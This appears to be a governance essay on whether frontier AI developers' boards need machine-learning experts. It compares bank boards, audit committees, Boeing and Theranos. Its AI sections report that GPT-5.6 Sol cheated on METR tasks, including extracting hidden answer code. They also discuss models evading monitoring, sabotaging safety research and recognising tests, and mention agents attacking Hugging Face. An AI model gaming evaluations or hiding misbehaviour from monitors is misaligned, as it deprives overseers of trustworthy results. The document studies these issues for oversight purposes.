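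Most of the judges lacked basic scientific and statistical knowledge, which they could have learned without becoming scientists. A physician, an actuary or an engineer would probably have done better, even without specialist knowledge of the evidence at issue. The survey is therefore better support for appointing directors who understand evidence than for requiring a machine-learning researcher on the board.

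Directors without machine-learning knowledge can sometimes expose a bad claim by asking a basic question. An American judge recalled asking a forensic witness for his method's error rate. The witness said it was zero, because every case he had testified in had ended in a conviction. No forensic training is needed to see that convictions don't prove the method accurate. An AI developer's staff would give a much more sophisticated answer, and if it was wrong, a director might need some technical training to see why.

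### A capability claim: GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

A test result from June 2026 shows how much of a capability claim a careful layperson could judge. METR (2026) tried to measure the "50 percent time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It is not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) pointed out. METR gives the model software tasks of different lengths, fits a curve of success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

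GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often, as far as METR could detect, than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
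|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; far outside the test's reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes probably makes the model appear to succeed at nearly every task, so the curve hardly falls within the lengths tested and the point where it crosses 50 percent is mostly guesswork.

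Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compared the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. It also noted that 11.3 hours, the figure from METR's standard method, is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. An executive could therefore have accurately told a board that the new model scored no better than a competitor's older one on METR's standard method, and the directors would have misjudged how much anyone knew.

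The table sorts the questions they might have asked by the knowledge needed to think of them.

| Question | Who would think of it | Answer in METR's account |
|---|---|---|
| Do the testers stand behind this number? | A careful layperson | No, they considered none of the three robust |
| Would another reasonable way of scoring change it? | A careful layperson | Yes, by a factor of more than 20 |
| Could OpenAI have blocked the findings? | A careful layperson | Yes, any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information |
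| Which tasks disappear if you discard the cheating? | Someone trained in statistics | Several of the long ones |
| Did the prompts or task wording encourage cheating? | Someone who has run such tests | Both can affect how often it happens |
| How much cheating went undetected? | Someone who has run such tests | Not given |
| Did OpenAI train the model not to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning? | Someone with safety expertise | METR credits OpenAI with refraining from this |
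| What is the model's true time horizon? | Anyone | Nobody could say from these tasks |
| If the next model cheats less, is it better behaved or better at hiding? | Someone with safety expertise | A conventional test before release cannot show which |

The most useful and easiest question for a director to ask was whether METR stood behind the number. A director who asked it would have learned that the number was not a sound basis for a decision. The director could then have asked what METR did rely on. METR used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. A layperson can see that part of the independent assessment rested on the developer's own figures.

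METR said that OpenAI's review of the report had not changed its conclusions, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It also thought it reasonable for developers to check such reports for confidential information.

Expertise makes the biggest difference in interpreting the cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Most laypeople would see a falling cheating rate as good news, while a director with safety expertise would ask how it had come down.

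Even that director could not answer every question in the table. METR's tasks were not suited to measuring a horizon of hundreds of hours, and METR said that checking whether models have learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Toner said in the WBOI interview that there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely and that companies are improvising. A machine-learning expert may therefore help a board most by telling it which disputes nobody can yet resolve, so that directors don't treat a confident answer as settled.

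### A risk claim: "low" beside 4 percent

Risk claims are harder to check, and developers often state them in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model on September 22, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Misalignment means a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Two weeks earlier, in his statement on joining OpenAI's board, Christiano had put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years.

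It might seem that one of them must be wrong, because most people would not call a 4 percent chance of catastrophe low. But they were not measuring the same thing:

| | Anthropic's rating | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Catastrophic harm from misalignment | Permanent loss of control over AI after a rapid rise in its capabilities |
| Systems | Anthropic's own models | Any company's, including models that do not exist yet |
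| Period | None attached to the rating | One year and three years |
| Form | A word | A percentage |
| Basis | A long written argument | Personal judgement |

Christiano could believe that Claude Opus 5.5 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and still give the same figures, because he is concerned about what happens once AI can do AI research by itself. Anthropic could also be right about its current models even if the industry as a whole is heading for disaster.

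Anthropic explains its rating in its 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026). The main worry is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with its work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by falsifying safety research. Anthropic argues from eight claims. Much depends on the first, that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. If that is true, finding no evidence of severe misalignment is a good reason to think there isn't any. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that this would be much weaker evidence if the claim were false.

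A lay director can follow that reasoning and question it, starting with the wording of the claims. Anthropic says that unknown misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely", but that harm from it is only "somewhat likely" to be prevented. The report covered models as of July 15, before the release of Claude Opus 5, so a director could also ask what new evidence supports the same rating for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) gives part of the answer, reporting that the model had the best results so far on the company's main automated alignment test. A director with safety expertise would want to know whether the model could tell it was being tested, another limitation that the report acknowledges.

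The change in the rating may be more informative than the rating itself. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that by September 1, 2026, the company had raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Some of those incidents were Anthropic's own, the earliest in April, but the company did not begin reviewing the relevant records until July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Any director could ask what this delay implies for the report's claim that Anthropic would probably catch a misbehaving model in time.

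METR also reviewed this part of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and METR's conclusions did not change. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. In Goldman's terms, this agreement has some evidential value, because the reviewers examined the reasoning critically and could have rejected it. A separate investigation would have had more, since any error in the facts Anthropic supplied could have misled both Anthropic and METR. The *Risk Report* also includes a review by Claude, and a director without technical training can see why a model's opinion of the case for its own safety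 deserves caution.

Christiano described his figures as a way of stating his subjective beliefs, not as precise or stable estimates from a model. Taken literally, they imply that the annual risk is growing. If it stayed at 4 percent, the total over three years would be about 11.5 percent (1 − 0.96³), so to reach 15 percent it would have to average nearly 6 percent in the second and third years. That increase fits his argument about accelerating research, but the figures are too rough for the decimals to mean much.

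An expert's knowledge is a good reason to take their argument seriously, but a weaker reason to believe that the annual risk of disaster is 4 percent rather than 1 or 10. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' are. This is probably too sweeping for fields such as weather forecasting, where experts quickly learn whether they were right. It is more plausible for an event that has never happened. Waiting a year would hardly help either, because a year without disaster is almost as likely if the true risk is 4 percent (96 percent likely) as if it is a tenth of 1 percent (99.9 percent likely).

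A board can still use claims like these. Anthropic's directors could ask what range of probabilities "low" covers, and which rating would stop a release. If nobody can answer, the word isn't yet much use for decisions. They could also ask in advance what evidence would raise the rating again, so that management cannot redefine it after an incident. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an outside review of the report but had not done so. The trustees would not need technical expertise to make that request.

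Christiano's 4 percent risk estimate could affect how much time and money OpenAI's directors think safety deserves, but they could not use it to approve or reject a particular model, because it covers the whole industry. They could ask him how much of the risk OpenAI can reduce by itself, and ask other directors and senior researchers to write down their own estimates before hearing his. If the answers ranged from 0.1 to 20 percent, the board would see how little people agreed and could ask those at each end to explain their estimates.

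### Which board tasks need an expert?

In both examples, a layperson could ask many of the important questions and understand the answers. Expertise mattered most where the right question was hard to think of, as with a falling cheating rate. If directors can already put a question into words, they can ask an outside specialist to answer it. If nobody on the board would think of the question, nobody will ask the specialist. This suggests the following division:

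| Board task | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Noticing that an important test or risk is missing from the papers | An expert director |
| Recognising which incidents, out of dozens, point to a serious problem | An expert director |
| Judging management's answer to a technical objection during the meeting | An expert director |
| Checking whether a test measured what staff say it measured | Expert help |
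| Trying to break the safeguards | Expert help |
| Finding the weakest step in a long argument about risk | Expert help |
| Making sure that staff followed the review procedure and told the truth about it | Neither |
| Asking who did the tests, who paid them and who could change their report | Neither |
| Comparing past predictions with what happened | Neither, in most cases |
| Deciding how much risk the public should bear | Neither, once someone has explained the risk |

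The tasks assigned to an expert director are the least certain part of this table. A non-voting specialist who attended every meeting and saw all the papers might do them equally well. Lay directors can learn from experience. After the Hugging Face attack, any of them would know to ask whether test agents can communicate with each other, though an expert might have asked beforehand.

The critic's argument therefore holds for a board with no expert member and no outside help, which would have to trust management on whatever it failed to ask about, but it does not show that every director needs machine-learning knowledge. Even when a board has an expert, the other directors still need to question that person, who may be wrong or may share the assumptions of the people presenting. A lawyer on the board, for example, can ask the expert how the board would know if the expert were mistaken.

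## What difference have expert directors made in other industries?

No one can yet measure what expert directors achieve at frontier AI developers, because there are only a few such companies and OpenAI's first outside machine-learning expert joined its board in 2024. Banks and other large companies have had specialists on their boards for much longer, and researchers have compared hundreds of those boards. Boeing and Theranos are useful individual cases because their products endangered people, and lawsuits and reporting have since revealed a good deal about what their directors knew and asked.

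### Bank boards in the 2008 crisis

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks bought securities backed by American home loans. These were hard to understand and lost much of their value when borrowers stopped paying. If expertise protects companies, banks with financial experts on their boards should have fared better in the crisis than other banks.

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks with a larger share of financial experts among their independent directors took more risk and performed slightly better before the financial crisis, but performed much worse during it. An earlier draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), found the same pattern in share returns, especially at larger banks.

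A CEO who wants to gamble might appoint experts who will approve, so the experts could be a result of a bank's risk-taking and not its cause. Minton and colleagues concluded that this did not explain their results. They thought the experts had supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. The study's main weakness is that the banks chose their own directors. A bank planning to trade complicated securities has good reason to recruit people who understand them, so its strategy could explain both the experts and the losses.

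German banks seem to show the opposite. Each has an executive board that runs the bank and a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the executives. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, collected the biographies of 593 supervisory board members at the 29 largest banks. They scored each person on 14 yes-or-no questions about education, finance and management, such as whether the person had worked in a bank or traded in financial markets.

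Among board members who represented the owners, 37 percent at privately owned banks had financial-market experience, compared with 10 percent at state-owned banks. For experience in American markets, the figures were 21 percent and less than 3 percent. Nearly half of the owners' representatives at state-owned banks were politicians and senior officials, very few of whom had worked in finance.

Hau and Thum then compared the scores with losses at the 25 banks that had published enough figures. Banks whose boards had more financial experience lost less. Hau and Thum calculated that an increase of one standard deviation in financial experience, a typical gap between boards, went with losses 46 percent smaller relative to the bank's assets. Converting their logarithms exactly gives about 37 percent. Education and management experience had no statistically significant link with losses, so chance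 could easily explain those patterns.

The sample has only 25 banks, and one of them, IKB, lost about 10 percent of its assets, while no other bank lost more than 3 percent. Hau and Thum counted IKB as state-owned because its largest shareholder was a state bank, although it was formally private. Without IKB, the average loss at the state-owned banks falls from 1.7 to about 0.9 percent of assets, which is still about twice the private banks' 0.4 percent.

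Hau and Thum also considered whether reckless CEOs had arranged to have weak boards. To rule this out, they looked only at differences in competence that came from state ownership and political appointments, which a CEO cannot control, and the link with losses remained. This method assumes that state ownership affected losses only through the board's competence. But the state-owned banks may also have had a weaker business and bought risky securities to make up for it. Hau and Thum suspect that weak boards caused the poor business too, which is plausible but hard to establish with so few banks.

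### How both findings could hold

The German comparison was largely between boards with some financial knowledge and boards with almost none. A supervisory board of regional politicians may not have known what questions to ask about American mortgages. Most American bank boards probably started with more knowledge, so adding another expert may not have had the same effect as adding the first. One exception was Citigroup, which had no independent director with extensive experience in banking and finance before its enormous mortgage losses, according to a press report cited in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (Wang, Xie and Zhu, 2015).

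Directors' aims matter as well as their knowledge. Suppose a bank has $100 in assets, with $5 funded by shareholders and the rest by lenders. It makes a bet with an equal chance of gaining or losing $10, so on average the bet earns nothing. But shareholders keep the whole $10 if it succeeds and lose only their $5 if it fails, so they gain $2.50 on average. The lenders, or the taxpayers who rescue them, lose $2.50 on average. A director who understands finance and serves the shareholders may knowingly support this bet, whereas a nervous layperson might vote against it.

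This would explain the American result even if the experts made no mistakes. A similar problem could arise at an AI developer, whose shareholders gain from an early release while the public bears most of the harm from a catastrophe. A machine-learning researcher who worked for the shareholders' benefit could make the company better at taking such risks. The rule that members of OpenAI's SSC must disregard shareholders' interests in safety decisions is therefore an important complement to their expertise.

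A third study complicates this explanation. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) examined 200 regional cooperative banks in Germany from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better. Customers own these banks and have equal votes whatever their stake, so the boards were under less pressure to take risks for shareholders. Froneberg and colleagues suggest that entrepreneurs on the boards were overconfident. Overconfident experts misjudge the odds, which is a different danger from serving the wrong interests. As is usual in such studies, the riskier banks may have sought out the experts.

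*Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, a later article by Hau, Radach and Thum, states that research in many countries has confirmed the link between competent supervision and bank performance. This is too confident, given the American and cooperative-bank results. It is safer to conclude that a bank board with almost no financial knowledge is dangerous, and that further expertise can either increase or reduce risk.

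### Accountants on audit committees

An audit committee is the part of the board that oversees a company's accounts and outside auditors. Its task is narrower than running a bank's risk policy, and its failures are easier to identify because a company that has published wrong figures must eventually issue a correction, known as a restatement.

In *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements* (2004), Abbott, Parker and Peters studied 88 companies that had restated their annual results without any allegation of fraud, matching each with a similar company that had not. Companies with a financial expert on the audit committee were less likely to have restated, as were those whose committees were fully independent and met at least four times a year. The matching accounts for differences such as size and industry, but not for how careful the management was. A careful company might recruit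 an accountant, hold more meetings and make fewer errors, even if the accountant never caught an error.

Defond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, asked which kind of financial expertise investors valued. They measured how share prices moved, relative to the wider market, over three days when companies announced 702 new audit-committee members. The appointments came before American rules required companies to disclose whether the committee had a financial expert. Prices rose when the new member had accounting experience, for example as a chief financial officer or auditor. Prices didn't react to the appointment of people with broader financial experience, such as chief executives who had supervised a finance department.

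The rise was concentrated at companies that were already well governed. DeFond and colleagues concluded that expertise improves oversight only when both the expert and the company have characteristics that let it be useful. For example, an accountant is little help on a committee that rarely meets or has to accept whatever management gives it.

*Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments*, a smaller study of 136 announcements between 1990 and 2001, also found that share prices rose when new members had financial expertise. Most of these announcements came from small companies that had chosen to publicise the appointment, which they would be most likely to do when they expected investors to approve. A larger limitation of both studies is that share prices measure what investors expect a director to do, and investors may be wrong.

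### Directors from the same industry

Wang and colleagues looked for effects of expert directors on the companies themselves, using a sample of 445 large American companies outside finance and utilities from 2000 to 2007. They counted an independent director as an industry expert if that person had been a director or executive at another company in the same broad industry. Such a director might monitor managers better because of their knowledge of the industry, or worse because of friendships in the industry and sympathy with its managers.

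The main measure was abnormal accruals, accounting adjustments that a company's business does not seem to explain. Large ones can be a sign that managers are manipulating profits. When industry experts made up 40 percent of an audit committee's independent members instead of none, abnormal accruals were about a quarter smaller than the average. Deliberate misreporting that led to a restatement was also 1.6 percentage points less common, compared with an average of 8.4 percent, although the statistical evidence was weaker.

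Wang and colleagues found no significant effect when they counted industry experts across the whole board. That makes sense, because directors outside the audit committee do not review the accounts closely. For an AI developer, this suggests that who sits on the committee that reads the safety reports matters more than how many experts are on the board. By that standard, Anthropic's lack of outside machine-learning expertise on its two-person safety and risk committee matters more than the same gap elsewhere on its board.

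Recent experience also seemed to matter. Directors who had worked in the industry within the previous ten years were associated with significantly smaller abnormal accruals, but those with only older experience were not. Executive experience looked more useful than experience as an outside director, and industry experts with an accounting background had about twice the effect of those without one. These comparisons are only suggestive. The estimates for older experience and for outside directors are so imprecise that the true effects could be similar to those of the other groups.

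The same caution applies to the finding that boards with more industry experts were more willing to dismiss CEOs who performed badly. The estimates for boards with many and few experts are almost the same (−2.08 and −1.88), and the sample contained only 70 forced departures. The estimate for boards with many experts just passes a lenient test of statistical significance and the other just misses it, which is weak evidence of a difference.

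Wang and colleagues tried to separate cause from correlation. They compared each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of permanent differences between companies. They also estimated the effect of expertise using only the variation predicted by the number of nearby companies in related lines of business, since companies recruit many directors locally. But that number predicted the presence of experts only weakly, and the resulting estimate was five times as large as the original, so it does little to confirm the original finding. The comparison of each company with itself is better evidence, though some third factor might still lead a company to recruit an industry expert and tighten its accounting in the same year.

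### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, false readings from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf. The fullest account of the board's conduct is in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), which allowed most of the case against the directors to continue. According to a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, the judge was deciding whether to dismiss the suit. She therefore relied on the shareholders' allegations, which had not been tested at trial. The allegations were unusually detailed because the shareholders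 had obtained board minutes and other internal papers.

On this account, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. The full board did not discuss safety regularly, and management was not required to report on it at set intervals. Its safety reports were occasional and mostly favourable. Employees' warnings reached management but not the board. According to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*, the shareholders also alleged that the board had a misplaced focus on rapid production.

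Shearman & Sterling's *Mission Critical Board Oversight* (2021) separates two alleged failures: the lack of an adequate reporting system for safety, and the decision to ignore a red flag. The first left the board without information. The second is harder to excuse, because Boeing's directors knew that a new aircraft had crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and newspapers soon reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the software. The board's first formal discussion of the crash was an optional call almost four weeks later, and in February the directors postponed their own investigation. They largely accepted management's assurance that the aircraft was safe. This showed a lack of curiosity, and they could have asked for an independent review without any engineering training.

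Boeing's board had aviation experience. Its chairman and CEO, Dennis Muilenburg, was an aerospace engineer, Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines, and David Calhoun had run General Electric's aircraft-engine business. But the outside directors' experience was mostly in management, and the director who knew the most about designing aircraft was Muilenburg, whom the others had to oversee. OpenAI's board had the same weakness in 2023, when its machine-learning experts worked for Altman.

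A specialist in flight safety might still have helped. Aviation rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a specialist who heard about MCAS would probably have asked what happened if its one sensor failed. But Boeing had classed a malfunction as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. The director would have had to challenge that assumption after engineers and regulators had accepted it. Before the first crash, the director could have asked about the sensor only if someone had told the board how MCAS worked.

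The directors settled the case for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety or a related field, and to appoint an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns. It had already set up a board safety committee in 2019. The ombudsman was arguably more useful than the new director, because the board had not heard employees' warnings.

By January 2024, Boeing's board included a former head of General Electric's aviation business. That month, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. Nobody died. Boeing's expert directors may have helped to prevent other accidents, so this one doesn't show that they were useless. But directors depend on inspections and records to learn about problems such as missing bolts, and both were deficient in this case.

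### Theranos and its statesmen

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at 19. She claimed that its technology could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. By 2014 investors valued the company at about $9 billion. But its own device ran only about a dozen kinds of test for patients, often unreliably, and the company used other manufacturers' machines for the rest. The journalist John Carreyrou exposed this in *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2015. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022.

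When Theranos was most celebrated, its directors included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, a former defence secretary, William Perry, and a retired general, James Mattis. They had little relevant knowledge. Two later members had medical backgrounds: Bill Frist, a senator who had been a heart surgeon, and William Foege, an epidemiologist who had led the US Centers for Disease Control. Neither was a specialist in laboratory testing. Surgeons use blood tests every day without having to check that the machines are accurate, much as a software founder can use an AI model without knowing how to test it.

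A laboratory scientist would have wanted to see, for each test, how often Theranos's result agreed with an established machine's result on the same blood. That comparison is standard practice in the field, but the statesmen might not have known to ask for it, so this is the clearest gap in knowledge in either case. But a layperson could still have asked whether Theranos was using its own device for patients' tests, or whether independent scientists had checked the results.

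Mattis, a Theranos director, testified at Holmes's trial that he had not known the company was running tests on other manufacturers' machines. Holmes was deceiving investors about the same technology, so she might have given a false answer to a director who asked about it. Boeing's managers withheld or overlooked important facts, but its board could at least have commissioned an investigation from people who knew how the aircraft worked. Theranos's directors needed evidence that did not come through Holmes.

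In 2014, Theranos director George Shultz heard from his grandson Tyler, who worked in the company's laboratory, that its devices were failing quality checks. Shultz believed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, instead. He was choosing between a young employee and a founder he admired, and he may have found it hard to judge their technical arguments. But he could have asked for a few dozen volunteers to give blood, with half of each sample going to Theranos and half to an ordinary laboratory. Any large differences between the results would have been obvious to anyone. Although Shultz's lack of knowledge made Holmes's story easier to believe, his failure to pursue such a check showed a lack of curiosity.

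Avie Tevanian, a former head of software at Apple, joined the board of Theranos in the company's early years and began to doubt what Elizabeth Holmes was telling the directors about products and revenue. He asked to see the contracts behind her forecasts, didn't get satisfactory answers, and left in 2007 after coming under pressure to resign. Holmes later held nearly all the shareholder votes, so the other directors could not easily have overruled her. A laboratory scientist on the board might have discovered the problem sooner and then had to choose between staying silent and resigning.

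### What carries over to AI

In accounting, aviation and blood testing, an expert director can compare the company's conduct with a standard that outsiders wrote, but AI developers mostly write their own standards.

| Field | Example of a standard | Who checks, besides the company |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Rules on when a sale counts as revenue | Outside auditors and the securities regulator |
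| Aviation | No single failure may cause a catastrophe | The aviation regulator, which delegates some checks to manufacturers' staff |
| Blood testing | Results must match known values within set limits | Government inspectors and outside suppliers of test samples |
| Frontier AI | The developer's own danger thresholds and safeguard requirements | Mostly evaluators who need the developer's cooperation |

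An AI expert on a board has less authority than an accountant, who can tell an executive that a figure breaks the rules. A machine-learning professor may be right that a model's safeguards are too weak, but management can find another professor who disagrees, and there may be no agreed test to settle the matter. An AI expert would therefore probably correct a board's mistakes less reliably than the audit-committee studies suggest.

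But a lack of standards also makes expertise more necessary. A layperson overseeing an AI release can't rely on an outside auditor to say whether the company followed the rules, as a layperson on an audit committee can, so someone has to judge whether the evidence is adequate. Parts of machine learning do have settled principles, such as not testing a model on questions from its training data, and on these an expert director of an AI company is in much the same position as an accountant.

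Recent experience probably matters even more in AI. Wang and colleagues used a ten-year cut-off, which would be far too long for AI. Someone who last built a learning system in 2016 would know many of the basic principles but would have missed nearly all the development of chatbots and agents. The preference for accountants over people with general financial experience also suggests that adjacent expertise may not be a good substitute for direct knowledge. However, investors' reactions to audit-committee appointments are weak evidence for a claim about AI safety, and judging risk draws on more fields than accounting does.

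The hardest problem in applying this research is that companies choose their directors. Kang, in *Board Structure, Director Expertise, and Advisory Role of Outside Directors*, attributes much of the mixed evidence on boards to this selection. It can bias results in either direction, because experts may look more effective than they are when cautious companies appoint them, and less effective when companies in trouble appoint them to reassure the public. OpenAI appointed Christiano in September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Someone comparing developers at the end of that year would find the most safety expertise on the board of the company with the best-known safety failure, but would learn almost nothing from this about whether expert directors help.

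## Can technical advisers supply what directors lack?

A board can also get technical knowledge from advisers who have no vote, as it already does with lawyers and auditors. How much these advisers help depends on who chooses them, whom they report to, what they can see, and whether the directors have to respond to their advice.

In March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of its AI work. Google picked the members, planned four meetings that year and did not announce any power for the council to stop a project. More than 2,000 employees objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her political views. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it, which it could do at will even though the council was supposed to question its work. The council never met, so nobody can judge the advice it would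 have given.

OpenAI has announced three of the five arrangements in the next table. The entries for the other two, board staff and internal audit, describe how they usually work or how their proponents designed them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the advisers? | Whom do they report to? | What can they see? | Must the board answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company experts on a board committee | The board, from management's staff | The CEO in their jobs, the board on the committee | Nearly everything in their own field | It promised to review their first recommendations |
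| Outside experts on retainer | OpenAI | Unclear | Whatever OpenAI shows them | No known duty |
| Staff of the board's own | The directors | The directors | Whatever the directors can demand | No, but the directors set the questions |
| Internal audit | Usually the board, together with management | The board, usually through a committee | Records and staff across the company | No, though management normally has to respond |
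| Outside assessors | OpenAI, by agreement with each organisation | OpenAI, the SSC and, after redactions, the public | Agreed models, records and staff | Apparently not |

### Company experts and retained experts

Five senior employees sat on the first SSC in 2024: Aleksander Madry (preparedness), Lilian Weng (safety systems), John Schulman (alignment science), Matt Knight (security) and Jakub Pachocki (chief scientist). They knew OpenAI's models better than any outsider could. Their membership also gave directors a chance to hear them disagree before management turned their views into a single recommendation.

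But all five worked for Altman, and they could advise the board only while they kept their jobs. OpenAI moved Madry to other work in July 2024, midway through the committee's 90-day review of safety processes. Schulman left for Anthropic in August, and Weng left OpenAI in November. These may have been ordinary career moves, but a board that relies on employees for technical advice can lose its advisers in any reorganisation.

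OpenAI promised to publish an update on the recommendations that the full board adopted. It did not promise to disclose the ones the board rejected, though outsiders would have learned more from those about how the directors treated expert advice.

The company also said it would retain outside experts to support the committee, naming two former officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Joyce had been director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, and Carlin, a lawyer, had run the Justice Department's national security division. They were well placed to advise on foreign hackers or the theft of a model, but neither had a background in machine learning. Joyce was already advising OpenAI on security, so if the committee had asked him whether the company's security was good enough, he would partly have been assessing his own advice.

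Retained experts usually answer the questions clients ask. This seriously limits their use to a lay board, whose main difficulty is thinking of the right question. The board could reduce the problem by sending the expert all its safety papers before each meeting and asking what was missing. OpenAI's announcement did not specify whether Joyce and Carlin would see all such papers.

### Staff who work for the board

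In *Board 3.0* (2019), the law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon argued that ordinary outside directors have too little information, too few resources and too weak a motive to challenge management on strategy. They proposed adding directors who spend far more time on the company, have more to gain from its success and have a staff of analysts. They based this on private equity, where a fund's partners sit on the boards of companies the fund owns and use the fund's analysts to check what managers tell them.

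The analysts would suit an AI developer's safety committee, but the financial incentive would not. Gilson and Gordon wanted directors to care more about the value of the business. A safety committee may have to delay a profitable model, and a director with a large shareholding would lose money from the delay.

Part-time directors need staff because there is so much to read. The agents involved in the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A director who spent one minute on each would need about 29 weeks of full-time work. If management chooses which incidents the directors hear about, the board depends on management's judgment, even when everyone is honest. A few analysts working for the committee could review the incident log every week, ask engineers about unusual cases and tell the chair what the official papers left out.

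In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. The nonprofit had not appointed a chief executive either. This is weak evidence that the SSC has no staff, since OpenAI discloses so little about the committee. The coalition asked OpenAI to publish the committee's funding and staffing figures and to explain what access the committee has to the company's technology. Money should not be the obstacle to staffing, because the PBC has agreed to provide the resources the nonprofit reasonably needs.

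Board staff would decide what reached the directors, who would then depend on them not to overlook anything important. But the staff would have less reason than management to play down a problem, provided they did not own shares in the company or hope for a job on one of its research teams.

### Internal audit

Many large companies employ internal auditors, who check how well the company controls its risks and report to the board instead of the managers they examine. These auditors are often described as the third of three lines of defence. The first line is the people who build and run the product, the second is the risk specialists who set rules and monitor compliance, and the auditors check whether the first two work.

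Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed the same for AI companies in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*. He argued that auditors could find weak risk practices and give the board a more accurate picture of the danger. An auditor checks whether staff ran the required tests, who could skip one, and what happened when a test went badly, but doesn't have to decide whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

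Such an audit might have caught the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. In spring 2026, an auditor could have listed every internal evaluation and marked the ones that the company's chain-of-thought monitors covered. This would have required patience and access to the systems more than a doctorate in machine learning. The audit would not have stopped the agents, but the directors would have known about the gap.

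Schuett acknowledged that audits add friction, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. This last limitation matters a good deal in AI, where the rules may be inadequate. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, an auditor could have reported that the *Preparedness Framework* had no safeguard standard for that level, but would have needed technical help to say what the standard should contain.

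### Employees who go to the board

Schuett also suggested that internal auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. OpenAI's directors learned about Microsoft's test in India from an employee in a corridor rather than through a proper channel. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier developers asked for a "verifiably anonymous" way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, according to Windows Central's *13 former and current OpenAI employees*. The anonymity must be verifiable because an employee who fears management will not rely on its promise of secrecy.

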